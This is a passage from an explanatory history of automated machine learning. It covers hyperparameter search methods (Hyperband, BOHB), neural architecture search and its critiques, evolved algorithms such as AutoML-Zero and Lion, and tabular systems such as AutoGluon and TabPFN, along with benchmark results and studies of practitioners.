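| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units. Training all 81 candidates fully would take 81 × 81 = 6,561 units, about 16 times as much. The 405-unit total includes retraining the survivors from scratch in each round. If the software saves the partly trained models and resumes training them, the total falls to 297 units.

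The unit can be the amount of data instead of training time, with a candidate training on a small sample at first and on larger samples later. *DEHB* (2021), which describes a later variant, explains that the method needs only an approximation that takes little compute and can rule out the poor parts of the search space.

The early ranking can be misleading. A neural network with a low learning rate improves slowly, so it could easily be in the bottom two thirds after one pass through the data even though it might end up best. Starting with fewer candidates and training each for longer makes this less likely, but it also reduces the chance that a very good candidate is among them. The right balance depends on how soon good candidates start to outperform the rest, which the user does not know in advance.

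### Hyperband: hedging against slow starters

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) dealt with this problem by running successive halving several times, with different balances between the number of candidates and the initial training each one gets. In the paper's example, the first run is the one in the table above. The second starts with 27 candidates at 3 units each, the third with 9 at 9 units, and the fourth with 6 at 27 units. The last run trains 5 candidates for the full 81 units and drops none, so it is ordinary random search. The first runs find good candidates with little training if early results are useful, and the last run still works if they are misleading. However, Hyperband takes up to five times as long as the best of the five runs would have taken alone.

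On three image datasets, Li and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters of a neural network, and Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. It also clearly beat Bayesian optimization on two of the datasets, but on the third, a version of SMAC with its own rule for early stopping did better. Another test used a classifier whose training time grows with the square of the amount of data, so training on small samples was especially quick. Hyperband tried more than 250 candidates in about 20 minutes, while the other methods tried three. It was about 70 times as fast as random search and 30 times as fast as Bayesian optimization. When there were only three hyperparameters to tune, Hyperband was only six times as fast as random search, because random search covers a small space reasonably well.

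In most of these experiments, repeating the most aggressive run would have worked even better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that nobody could have known it beforehand.

The Hyperband paper's least favorable test used Auto-sklearn's search space. It compared Hyperband, random search and two Bayesian methods, SMAC and TPE, on 117 of the OpenML datasets for an hour each, with meta-learning switched off to make the comparison fair. The Bayesian methods ranked ahead of Hyperband on test error, but by less than on validation error, a sign of overfitting. Random search with twice the time ranked ahead of them all. Hyperband could help little because many of the datasets were so small that starting a run took longer than the training it saved. On the 21 datasets where smaller samples did save time, Hyperband came first by a very small margin.

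The differences in test error were also tiny, with every method within half a percentage point of random search on nearly all of the 117 datasets. In a space that experts had already filled with good algorithms, the choice of search method mattered little, and doubling the computing time helped more than a cleverer search. This also helps explain Auto-sklearn's strong results with meta-learning, since a good starting point matters most when an hour is too short for the search to learn much.

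### BOHB: learning which candidates to try

Hyperband sets how long to train each candidate, but it picks candidates at random, without using the results of earlier trials. Bayesian optimization therefore overtakes it given enough time. *BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) combined the two. It keeps Hyperband's schedule for dropping candidates but chooses most of them with a model similar to TPE, which compares the settings of good trials with those of the rest.

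BOHB modifies TPE by estimating a single density over all hyperparameters together. TPE estimates a separate density for each hyperparameter, so it can miss, for example, that a high learning rate works only with a large batch size.

BOHB trains some candidates far longer than others, and its model uses only the results from the longest training budget that has enough trials, which means nine when there are six hyperparameters. Early in the search, the model therefore relies on short, unreliable runs, and it moves to longer ones as they accumulate. BOHB still picks a fixed share of its candidates at random, so that it will eventually find good settings even if the short runs are misleading.

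Falkner and colleagues tested BOHB on six hyperparameters of a neural network, using six datasets. So that they could repeat the experiments many times, they replaced the training with a model that predicted its results. Hyperband was about three times as fast as random search at first, but random search had nearly caught up by the end. BOHB started as quickly as Hyperband, reached Hyperband's final result 100 times sooner, and then beat the ordinary Bayesian methods as well.

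In a test with real training runs, BOHB tuned four settings of an image classifier on 19 machines. The whole search took less computation than fully training three candidates on each machine, and the resulting network had a test error of 2.8%. BOHB did worse on an artificial problem with 64 hyperparameters. The short runs were too noisy to help BOHB's model, and SMAC and TPE, which used only full-length runs, overtook it.

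### Auto-sklearn 2.0

The Freiburg group won the second ChaLearn challenge with PoSH Auto-sklearn, which combined several of these ideas and takes its name from "portfolio" and "successive halving". *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (Feurer et al., 2020) presented a new version of the system based on this entry.

The portfolio replaces the 38 meta-features. Instead of looking for similar datasets, the system starts every search with the same fixed list of pipelines. The developers chose the list in advance so that at least one pipeline on it would do well on almost any dataset. They built it greedily, much like the ensembles. Suppose that there are three earlier datasets and three pipelines with these errors:

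| Pipeline | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 12% | 35% | 19% |
| Q | 12% | 11% | 37% | 20% |
| R | 30% | 28% | 8% | 22% |

P has the lowest average error, so it goes on the list first. Trying both P and Q on each dataset and keeping the better one would give an average error of 18.7%, compared with 10% for P and R. R therefore comes second, even though Q has a lower average error than R, because R does well on the kind of dataset on which P fails. The list does not depend on any measure of similarity between datasets, so errors in such a measure cannot affect it.

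Successive halving then lets the system go through the portfolio quickly, which matters most for large datasets and short time limits. The search favours algorithms that train in rounds, such as gradient boosting, because the system can pause and compare them before they finish.

These additions required users to choose between successive halving and full training, and between a single validation set and cross-validation. Cross-validation suits a dataset of 500 examples, where a single validation set gives a noisy score and the extra training takes little time. With a million examples, a single validation set is accurate and training time is the main constraint. Feurer describes this choice as a hyperparameter problem at the level of the AutoML system. The third innovation of Auto-sklearn 2.0 is a selector that chooses a strategy from simple properties of the new dataset, such as its size.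 The developers trained it on the results of different strategies on earlier datasets.

The team compared the two versions on 39 datasets from a public AutoML benchmark. Feurer reports that the new version did substantially better in 10 minutes than the old one did in an hour, and that it reduced the relative error by up to a factor of 4.5. Relative error measures how far a result is from the best one found on the same dataset, so the share of wrong predictions did not fall 4.5-fold. The developers ran this comparison themselves, and later benchmarks compared Auto-sklearn with newer systems such as AutoGluon.

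The selector can choose only among strategies that the developers gave it. Feurer expects such systems to leave experts more time to prepare data and formulate the problem better.

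## Neural architecture search and the claim that computing could replace expertise, 2016 to 2020

Auto-sklearn's algorithms learn from tables of ready-made features. Deep neural networks, which by 2016 had become the leading method for images, speech and translation, work out their own features from raw data. This spares developers much of the work on features, but they still have to design the network's architecture. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using weights learned in training. Developers have to decide how many layers there are, what each one computes and how they connect. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the Google researcher Quoc Le said of this design work, "We do it by intuition."

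Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) describes each method by its search space, how it explores that space and how it estimates a candidate's performance. Estimating performance takes most of the computation because it usually involves training the candidates.

### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The networks it designed consisted of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image to detect patterns. For each layer, the controller chose the filters' height and width, each from 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. These options allow 64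 kinds of layer and about 10²⁷ networks of 15 layers. The controller also chose which earlier layers fed into each layer, which makes the number of possible networks much larger.

The search repeated three steps:

1. The controller writes a description of a network as a string, one choice at a time. It gives every option a probability, which depends on the choices it has already made, and draws one option at random.
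2. The software builds the network that the string describes, trains it on 45,000 images and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others.
3. The controller receives a reward based on this accuracy. If the reward is above the recent average, the choices in that string become more likely in future. If it is below, they become less likely.

Learning from rewards instead of correct answers is called reinforcement learning. After a batch of m networks, Zoph and Le's rule changes the controller's weights in the direction

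(1/m) · Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) · (Rₖ − b)

Here P is the probability the controller gave to the t-th choice in the k-th network's string, and ∇ log P is the direction that raises this probability fastest. Rₖ is that network's reward, and b is a moving average of earlier results.

For CIFAR-10 the reward was the cube of the accuracy, which widens the gaps between good networks. If the baseline b is 0.73, a network with 92% accuracy gets a reward of 0.78, and every choice in its string becomes a little more likely, while a network with 88% accuracy gets 0.68, and its choices become less likely. Every choice in a string gets the same credit, whether or not it helped, so the controller has to try many networks to learn which choices matter.

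Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives the duration as two weeks, which makes 11,200 GPU-days.

The final network misclassified 3.65% of the test images. A human-designed network of a similar type misclassified 3.74% and was slightly slower, while the best human-designed network in the comparison misclassified 3.46%. But people had contributed a good deal to the 3.65% result. In its simplest version, the search found a network with an error of 5.50%. Letting the controller also choose how far the filters move at each step enlarged the search space, and the error rose to 6.01%. Zoph and Le then fixed the positions of two layers that shrink the image and let the controller design blocks of three layers, which lowered the error to 4.47%. Adding 40 filters to every layer after the search brought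 it down to 3.65%.

The method did better on language. The controller generated a recurrent cell, the unit that language models of that period applied to each word in turn, using the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The resulting model had a perplexity of 62.4, while the previous best was 66.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The same cell slightly improved a translation system without any tuning, so other people could reuse it on other problems.

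### From thousands of GPU-days to four

Zoph, Le and colleagues next developed NASNet, which searches for a small building block, or cell, instead of a whole network. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, describe a typical search space of this kind, in which a cell has four nodes. Each node takes two inputs from earlier nodes or cells and applies one of seven operations to each input, such as a 3×3 convolution or an average over neighbouring pixels. This gives about a billion possible cells. The search designs one cell that preserves the size of the image and one that reduces it, and people decide how to stack them.

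Cells also let researchers search on a small problem and use the result on a large one. In Li and Talwalkar's experiments, the search used stacks of eight cells and the final network had 20. Google found the NASNet cell on CIFAR-10 and used it to build a network for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs.

AmoebaNet, also from Google, replaced the controller with evolution, which TPOT had already used for pipelines. In each cycle, the search draws a few networks at random from the population, trains a slightly changed copy of the best one and discards the oldest network, however good. A network that scored well by luck therefore soon disappears, and its design survives only if its copies score well too.

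NASNet and AmoebaNet still trained every candidate from scratch. ENAS (Efficient Neural Architecture Search), published in 2018, avoided this through weight sharing. It treats all candidates as parts of one large network with a single set of weights. For each small batch of training images, the software picks one candidate and updates only the weights that this candidate uses. A new candidate uses weights from the large network, so the software can test it without training it first.

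DARTS (Differentiable Architecture Search), from the same year, also shares weights but has no controller. During the search, each connection in a cell computes a mixture of all possible operations. The mixture might start with equal shares and move to 50% of a 3×3 convolution, 30% of a 5×5 convolution and 20% of an average. Small changes in these shares cause small changes in the error, so DARTS can adjust them by gradient descent, the same method that trains the network's weights. At the end, it keeps only the operation with the largest share on each connection.

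Li and Talwalkar collected the costs and results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Search | GPU-days | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | Controller, full training | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution, full training | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Controller, shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent, shared weights | 4 | 2.76% |

The figure for ENAS covers a single search, while the one for DARTS covers four, and picking the best of the four results took another day. GPUs also differ in speed, but that can explain only a small part of the 500-fold difference between NASNet and DARTS.

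### Data and a hundred times the computing

In May 2017 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the controller method at the company's developer conference under the name AutoML, already the name of the whole field. Pichai hoped that within three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to design neural networks for their own needs, which only a few people with PhDs could do at the time. MIT Technology Review reported that the technique was still too expensive for wide use, and that the project suited Google's cloud computing business, which trailed Amazon's and Microsoft's.

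In his 2018 slides *Systems and Machine Learning*, Jeff Dean, the head of Google Brain, gave the current recipe as "ML expertise + data + computation" and asked whether "data + 100X computation" could replace it. He estimated that 10,000 organisations were using machine learning in real products, while 10 million had data that they should be using for it (Hart, 2018, *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*). There were too few experts to serve them all, but the shortage would no longer matter if software could solve each new problem without an expert.

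Dean added the condition that automated search needs a good measure of something the user cares about. Choosing that measure also takes expertise, as with the 30-day rule in the KKBOX competition.

### Rachel Thomas's objections

Rachel Thomas, who taught a popular free course in deep learning, published a detailed critique of these claims in 2018. She questioned whether hundreds of thousands of developers needed new architectures, since most could use transfer learning. In transfer learning, a developer takes a network already trained on a large dataset and trains it a little further on a small one. This works because many kinds of pictures share features such as corners, circles and wheels. Transfer learning needs much less data and computing than training from scratch, and usually gives better results on small datasets.

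Searching for an architecture for every dataset rests on the opposite assumption, that each dataset has its own best network. Thomas had seen no evidence for this and knew of no major competition that architecture search had won. The two approaches are also hard to combine, because a newly designed network has no trained weights to start from, and a developer who wants to reuse trained weights cannot change the architecture much. Thomas suggested that a few researchers should search for architectures and publish them for everyone else to adapt. Google had done much the same with NASNet, and its first commercial AutoML product, an image classifier, relied partly on transfer learning.

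Thomas also objected to the amount of computing required. Few organisations could spend 3,150 GPU-days on one search. Google had a financial interest in persuading people that they needed more computing, although Thomas granted that this did not make the claim false. Many of the advances that had made deep learning easier to use were new ideas that needed no extra hardware, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. ENAS, which Dean co-authored, had cut the computing needed for a search about a thousandfold. Thomas found it odd that only a month later Dean was recommending methods that used 100 times more computing.

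The objection to the cost soon became much weaker. At Thomas's figure of 50 cents an hour for a rented GPU, NASNet's search would have cost $24,000 and DARTS's $48. The argument about transfer learning did not depend on the price, and neither did Thomas's remaining objection, that for many projects the architecture is far from the hardest or slowest part. By Amdahl's law, automating the design would speed up such projects only a little.

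Thomas did think architecture search was good at finding new architectures. With some improvements to its training, AmoebaNet was at the time the cheapest way to train an ImageNet classifier on a single machine. Dean's emphasis may have shifted somewhat by the following year. The abstract of Dean's (2019) keynote, *An Overview of Google's Work on AutoML and Future Directions*, points to systems that learn a very large number of tasks and use what they have learned to solve new ones, which is closer to transfer learning than to a separate search for each problem.

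### The random-search controls

Thomas had asked whether people needed the new architectures, and in 2019 two groups asked whether the search methods were the reason those architectures performed well. Zoph and Le had found their controller clearly better than random search, but later papers made weaker comparisons. The ENAS paper compared its result with one random architecture, and the DARTS paper compared its results with eight on the Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10.

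Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing as DARTS used, and applied a form of successive halving that kept the best quarter of the random architectures in each round. On CIFAR-10, they tested more than 700 architectures in nine GPU-days and reached an average test error of 3.03%. DARTS reached 2.78% when they reran it, a difference of 25 images in a test set of 10,000. The DARTS paper had reported 3.29% for random search, so the fairer comparison roughly halved DARTS's advantage.

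Li and Talwalkar then combined random search with weight sharing, and the average error over six runs fell to 2.92%. On the Penn Treebank, one run reached a perplexity of 55.5, better than any previous architecture search, though a human-designed model had already reached 54.4. A second run reached only 56.5, so results from single runs were unreliable, but most papers reported nothing else. Of 12 architecture-search papers at leading conferences, none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

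Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) made an even simpler comparison in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*. They picked architectures at random from the search space and trained them in the same way as those the search methods had chosen, repeating this ten times for each method. NAO, the fourth row in the table, learns to predict how well an architecture will perform.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Penn Treebank validation perplexity |
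|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 96.44% | 60.13 |
| ENAS | 96.79% | 59.88 |
| DARTS | 96.62% | 60.61 |
| NAO | 96.86% | 61.99 |

On the Penn Treebank, two of the three methods did worse on average than random picks. On CIFAR-10, ENAS and NAO beat random picks by more than chance would explain, but by less than half a percentage point. The random picks had an error of 3.56%, slightly lower than the 3.65% that Zoph and Le had obtained after training 12,800 networks. Some of that progress came from better training techniques, but much of it came from the search space, which people had designed so well that almost any network in it was good. In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) likewise found that accuracy varied little within such a space, and that the overall structure people had designed mattered more than the operations the search had chosen.

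A narrow search space is only part of the explanation, because the searches also failed to find the best networks in it. Yu and colleagues showed this in small spaces where they knew how good every candidate was. With 32 possible recurrent cells, none of the three methods found the best one in ten attempts. The cause was weight sharing, in which each candidate uses weights that also have to serve many other networks. A candidate's score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would do with weights of its own. Yu and colleagues compared the candidates' rankings with shared weights and with their own weights, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged −0.004 for the recurrent cells and 0.195 for the largest of several spaces of image networks.

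The search methods improved when they were trained on true accuracies instead of estimates from weight sharing. In a collection of 423,624 image networks, the probability that ENAS would beat random search with the same budget rose from 7% to 90%. Weight sharing had reduced the computation needed for the search but made its accuracy estimates poor. This problem had been hard to see because the search space was good enough that even a poorly guided search found good networks. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) also found room for better searches in this collection. Picking the best of 2,000 random networks gave an average accuracy of 93.66%, while the best network available had 94.18%.

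If the search space matters most, automating its design is more valuable than automating the search. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a system that attempts this. A planner proposes 10 to 20 parts of a network that could vary and four to eight alternatives for each, which gives at least a million combinations. The system then tries at most 160 of them on small versions of the task.

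### AutoML-Zero: evolving the whole learning algorithm

Google researchers tried to reduce the human contribution differently, by removing expert-designed components from the search space. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) argue in *AutoML-Zero* that such components bias a search towards algorithms people already know, and that designing a good search space is a burden on researchers. Their search space contains short programs made from 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. It has no layers and no ready-made way to calculate gradients.

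Each program has three parts, which all start out empty. Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an example into a prediction, and Learn uses the correct answer to update the memory. The search uses the same kind of evolution as AmoebaNet. Each mutation inserts or removes an instruction, alters one, or replaces a whole part with random instructions.

Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Real and colleagues first searched for programs that could fit a linear relationship as well as a standard method does. Even when they allowed only the necessary operations and fixed the program's length, only about one random program in 10 million was good enough. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones. The choice of search method therefore mattered here, unlike in the spaces of ready-made cells.

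They then generated data with small neural networks and used evolution to search for a program that could learn from them. With data from a single network, the search produced a program with that network's weights written into the code. With 100 different networks, a program with fixed weights would fail on most of the tasks, and the search produced a two-layer neural network together with backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight contributed to the error. The rediscovery is striking, although the researchers had limited the search to the operations that such a network needs.

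The main experiment removed these restrictions. Each task was to distinguish two classes of small images, such as two kinds of object from CIFAR-10 or two handwritten digits, with each image reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers. Each run used 10,000 processor cores for five days. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program outperformed a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of classes.

Real and colleagues took the best program, tuned its constants and tested it on full-size CIFAR-10 images. It classified 84.1% correctly, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a simpler linear method. They had tuned both of these methods with as much computing as the whole search had used. The program used several techniques that researchers already knew: adding noise to its inputs, multiplying inputs with each other, scaling its gradients to a fixed length and combining the weights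 from all its training steps.

Evolution also adapted the algorithms to the task. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, a known protection against overfitting, while none of 30 runs with 800 examples did. When training had to be short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that falls over time, compared with 3 of 30 when it could be longer.

The programs that AutoML-Zero evolved were still far from the best image classifiers. The researchers had kept the search space simple, so it could not express convolutions, and they had to work hard to understand the evolved code. AutoML-Zero showed that a search could find learning methods from very basic parts, but it did not find any that people needed.

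### Lion: a discovery that came into use

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, got a useful result by searching only for a better optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. They had to start from AdamW, the optimizer that most researchers already used, because the best of two million random programs was still much worse.

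The search tested each program on a small training task that took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. In total, the search used about 3,000 TPU-days. Programs that did well on these small tasks often failed on larger ones, so the team tested the best programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times as large, and kept only those that still beat the baseline.

The winning program contained several odd steps, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, which the researchers removed by hand because they made no difference. They named the remaining rule Lion. For each weight w, with gradient g and a running average m of past gradients, it computes

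u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

where η is the learning rate and λ controls how strongly the rule pulls weights towards zero. If m is 0.2 and g is −1, the sum is 0.08, so u is 1. It would also be 1 if the sum were 8, so apart from the pull towards zero, every weight moves by the same amount. AdamW has to store two running averages for every weight and Lion only one. One image model that needed at least 16 TPU chips with AdamW needed only eight with Lion.

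Chen and colleagues report that Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to two percentage points and cut the computing needed to train others by up to a factor of five. Google now uses it to train a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. Lion's advantage shrank with small batches of data. On the team's largest language dataset, models of up to 7.5 billion weights trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with the existing optimizer, though they did slightly better on other language tasks.

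A separate evolutionary search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also produced a rule based on signs, which makes it less likely that Lion was a fluke. But that search used training runs of only 500 steps, and its rule kept parts of Adam, which AdamW is based on. The review *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the abrupt jump in the sign function can keep some models from settling on a solution.

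Independent tests of other optimizers suggest caution about the larger savings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested 11 proposed optimizers for language models and found speed-ups very different from those in earlier papers. Researchers had reported that Muon, a newer human-designed optimizer, was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but the team that reported a factor of two had given AdamW an unusually low learning rate. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), one version of Muon saved only about 10% on a model with 1.2 billion weights. Chen and colleagues say they tuned every optimizer well for each task, which would remove the error caused by a poorly tuned baseline.

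AutoML-Zero and Lion both relied on random changes to programs, and nearly all such changes are useless. Later systems such as AlphaEvolve have a language model propose the changes instead.

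## What AutoML took over in practice and what it left to people, 2018 to 2026

Neural architecture search was developed for images and text, but many business datasets, such as KKBOX's customer records, are tables. The leading AutoML systems for tables gradually moved away from searching, first by combining standard models and later by using a single pretrained network.

### AutoGluon: combining default models

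Auto-WEKA and Auto-sklearn spent most of their time searching for a good algorithm and good settings. Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) objected in *AutoGluon-Tabular* that such searches waste a lot of computing on candidates that a competent data scientist would never try. AutoGluon, the software they developed at Amazon, trains a short, fixed list of models with default settings and spends the rest of its time combining them. The models are neural networks, random forests, a more random variant of these forests, nearest neighbours and two kinds of boosted trees.

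An Auto-sklearn ensemble gives each model a fixed weight, which is the same for every customer. AutoGluon uses stacking, in which further models learn how to combine the predictions of the first ones. Suppose a churn table has 1,000 customers and 76 features, and AutoGluon uses six kinds of model and two layers:

1. Divide the customers at random into five groups of 200. For each kind of model, train five copies, each on 800 customers, and let each copy make predictions for the 200 it has not seen.
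2. Add these predictions to the table as six new columns, next to the 76 features.
3. Train the same six kinds of model on the larger table, with the same settings and again in five copies each.
4. Combine the second layer's predictions by ensemble selection, the greedy method that Auto-sklearn uses.

This makes 60 trained models. Because the second layer also receives the original features, it can learn, for example, that the nearest-neighbour model is reliable for long-standing customers but not for new ones.

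Step 1 uses only predictions for customers the model was not trained on, because a model that has memorised its training data predicts the customers in that data almost perfectly. A second layer trained on such predictions would rely heavily on that model and do badly on new customers. If there is time, AutoGluon repeats the process with new random groups and averages the results, which helps most with small datasets.

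Erickson and colleagues compared AutoGluon with five other systems on 39 datasets, allowing four hours per dataset. AutoGluon did best on 23. Auto-sklearn beat it on six, lost on 27 and failed on the other six. They also entered AutoGluon in 11 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions. It beat about 99% of the human teams in two of these, but an average of 70% over the seven competitions in which every system worked.

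AutoGluon can also tune hyperparameters, but the team left this off throughout. Without stacking and repeated bagging, AutoGluon was usually no better after four hours than the full version was after one. More search time did not always help the other systems. Auto-sklearn did worse after four hours than after one on 12 of 29 datasets, possibly because of overfitting.

The Hyperband paper found that the choice of search method hardly affected test error in Auto-sklearn's search space. When most candidate models are already good, combining them can help more than searching for a slightly better one.

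Search and stacking can complement each other. In *Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020), a system that searches over neural networks did better overall than AutoGluon without stacking but slightly worse than AutoGluon with stacking. Its developers expected adding stacking to their system to improve it further.

### The AutoML Benchmark

AutoGluon's developers had run these comparisons themselves. In *AMLB*, Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022) set up an open benchmark and worked with each system's developers to make sure the system ran correctly. They tested nine systems on 71 classification tasks and 33 regression tasks (predicting a number, such as a house price). Each system had one hour or four hours on a cloud machine with eight processors. If a system crashed, the team scored it as if it had made the same prediction for every case. Ignoring crashes would have favoured unreliable systems, because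 crashes were more common on difficult datasets.

AutoGluon had the best average rank in almost every setting and TPOT the worst, while the other systems were close together. AutoGluon's lead over the runner-up was generally too small to be statistically significant, but it was large on classification datasets with more than about 8,000 rows. On smaller tables with few features, the best systems did about equally well. These results are for the versions available in 2023, or in a few cases 2021. The ranking excluded Auto-sklearn 2.0 because its developers had used many of the same datasets to build its list of starting pipelines.

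Running the systems for four hours instead of one improved results only slightly. Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that the search spaces limited the results. If the best result requires stacking, a system that cannot stack will not reach it however long it runs.

AutoGluon predicted accurately but very slowly, because it runs many models for each prediction. Prediction speeds differed between systems by several orders of magnitude. Slow predictions may not matter to a company that scores its customers once a month, but a company whose website must respond while a customer waits might prefer a faster, less accurate system.

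### TabPFN: training in advance instead of searching

AutoGluon still trains dozens of models for every new table, while TabPFN needs no training on the user's table. Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller, Katharina Eggensperger and Frank Hutter published the first version of TabPFN in 2023. Eggensperger and Hutter had also worked on Auto-sklearn.

TabPFN is a neural network that its developers train once, on artificial tables:

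1. A program generates a table by inventing a rule that connects the features to the labels, and divides the rows into training rows and test rows.
2. The network receives the training rows with their labels and the test rows without, and predicts the missing labels.
3. The developers' software adjusts the network's weights to make the correct labels more probable, then moves on to another table.

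The rule is different in every table, so to do well the network has to learn a general method for predicting from labelled examples. If 70% of comparable customers in similar artificial tables cancelled, the best prediction is 70%. The weights stay fixed after this training. A user supplies a labelled table of past customers and a list of current ones, and the network can output the current customers' probabilities of cancelling in a single pass, though the newest versions by default average several passes over rearranged copies of the table.

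TabPFN therefore replaces a separate search on each dataset with a large amount of computing in advance. People now design the program that generates the tables instead of the search space, since the network learns to expect the kinds of data that this program produces. For the version described in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs changed the program to produce more tables with many columns and more tables whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows. The first version of TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 features, while TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, can handle a million rows and 6,000 features.

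The main public ranking of models for tabular data is *TabArena*. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, after removing duplicates, artificial data and datasets with errors, among others. They rank models by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. When TabArena started, pretrained networks like TabPFN already performed best on small datasets, while ensembles of different models performed best overall.

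TabPFN-3.5 ranked first among 89 methods. The standard version led AutoGluon 1.6 by 130 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 68%, and needed a fifth of the time. Prior Labs made these comparisons itself, and Hutter belongs to both Prior Labs and the TabArena team. The two approaches also overlap, since AutoGluon 1.5 included an older TabPFN among its models, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026).

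TabArena includes only datasets that can sensibly be divided at random into training and test rows. A random split doesn't suit churn prediction, where a model learns from past months and has to predict a later one, by which time customers' behaviour may have changed. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that adds such datasets and others whose test rows come from, for example, a hospital that is not in the training data. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 came first overall on BeyondArena too, but that tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks were still better on time-ordered data, grouped data and tables with more than 100,000 rows. Tuning therefore still helps on time-ordered problems like KKBOX's.

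### What practitioners hand over and what they keep

In a survey that Gijsbers and colleagues cite, 69% of 307 practitioners had at least partly automated model selection and tuning. For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 AutoML users, from a supply-chain manager to machine-learning researchers. The table shows how many did each task by hand and how many automated at least part of it.

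| Task | Only by hand | At least partly automated |
|---|---|---|
| Turning business needs into a prediction task | 4 | 0 |
| Collecting data | 12 | 0 |
| Cleaning and exploring data | 12 | 3 |
| Creating features | 4 | 5 |
| Choosing a model | 0 | 8 |
| Tuning hyperparameters | 0 | 11 |
| Deploying the model | 5 | 6 |

Everyone in the study used AutoML, but many also repeated the modelling by hand to check the software's results. The zeros for choosing and tuning models therefore do not mean that nobody still did this by hand.

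The participants valued AutoML more for saving time than for improving accuracy. Two reported it made them about ten times as fast at developing models. One compared 50 models in the time colleagues working by hand needed for two or three. But a beginner took longer than before, because the software suggested so many unfamiliar models to explore.

Some of the remaining manual work is hard to automate because it depends on information outside the table. Most AutoML tools can fill in missing values, for instance, but the right way depends on why they are missing. An empty field for a customer's last login could mean the customer has never logged in or the system lost the record. Participants also had to explain their models to colleagues, and several switched to manual development for important projects because they did not trust a model they had not built.

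*Automating Data Science* (De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues, 2021) argues that model building was the easiest part of data science to automate because it has a precise goal and depends little on the subject matter. Preparing data is more open-ended. Deciding which questions to ask of the data is the hardest part to automate because it is open-ended and also requires knowledge of the subject.

Later studies found a similar division of work. In *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* (2023), Calefato, Quaranta and Lanubile tested 12 tools on two software engineering datasets. The tools could produce better models than researchers had built by hand, but they supported some stages of the work much better than others. In *AutoML in The Wild* (2023), Sun, Song and colleagues interviewed 19 users, who decided case by case whether to use AutoML.

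### How much of the work AutoML reached

Participants in Xin and colleagues' study spent about half of their time preparing data and did about 80% of those tasks by hand. De Bie and colleagues cite an estimate that data preparation often takes 80% of the human effort. These estimates leave 20% to 50% for everything else, including modelling, reports and deployment. AutoML mainly automated the modelling, so it probably covered well under half of the work.

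Even if all the remaining time went to modelling and AutoML made modelling ten times as fast, by Amdahl's law the whole project would be only 1.8 times as fast with the first figure and 1.2 times as fast with the second. Both figures are rough, since one comes from 16 people and the other is a general estimate. Xin and colleagues' participants were also already using AutoML, so modelling may have taken up more of their time before they adopted it.

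### Why large language models need a different method

All of these systems work only if developers can afford to train many models. A full training run of the largest language models is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times with different settings. Hyperband saves a lot of computation by dropping weak candidates early, but it still requires starting many runs of the large model. Developers therefore experiment on small models and use the results to make decisions about the large one.

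One way to do this is with a scaling law, a formula that developers fit to the results of small training runs and use to predict those of larger ones. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

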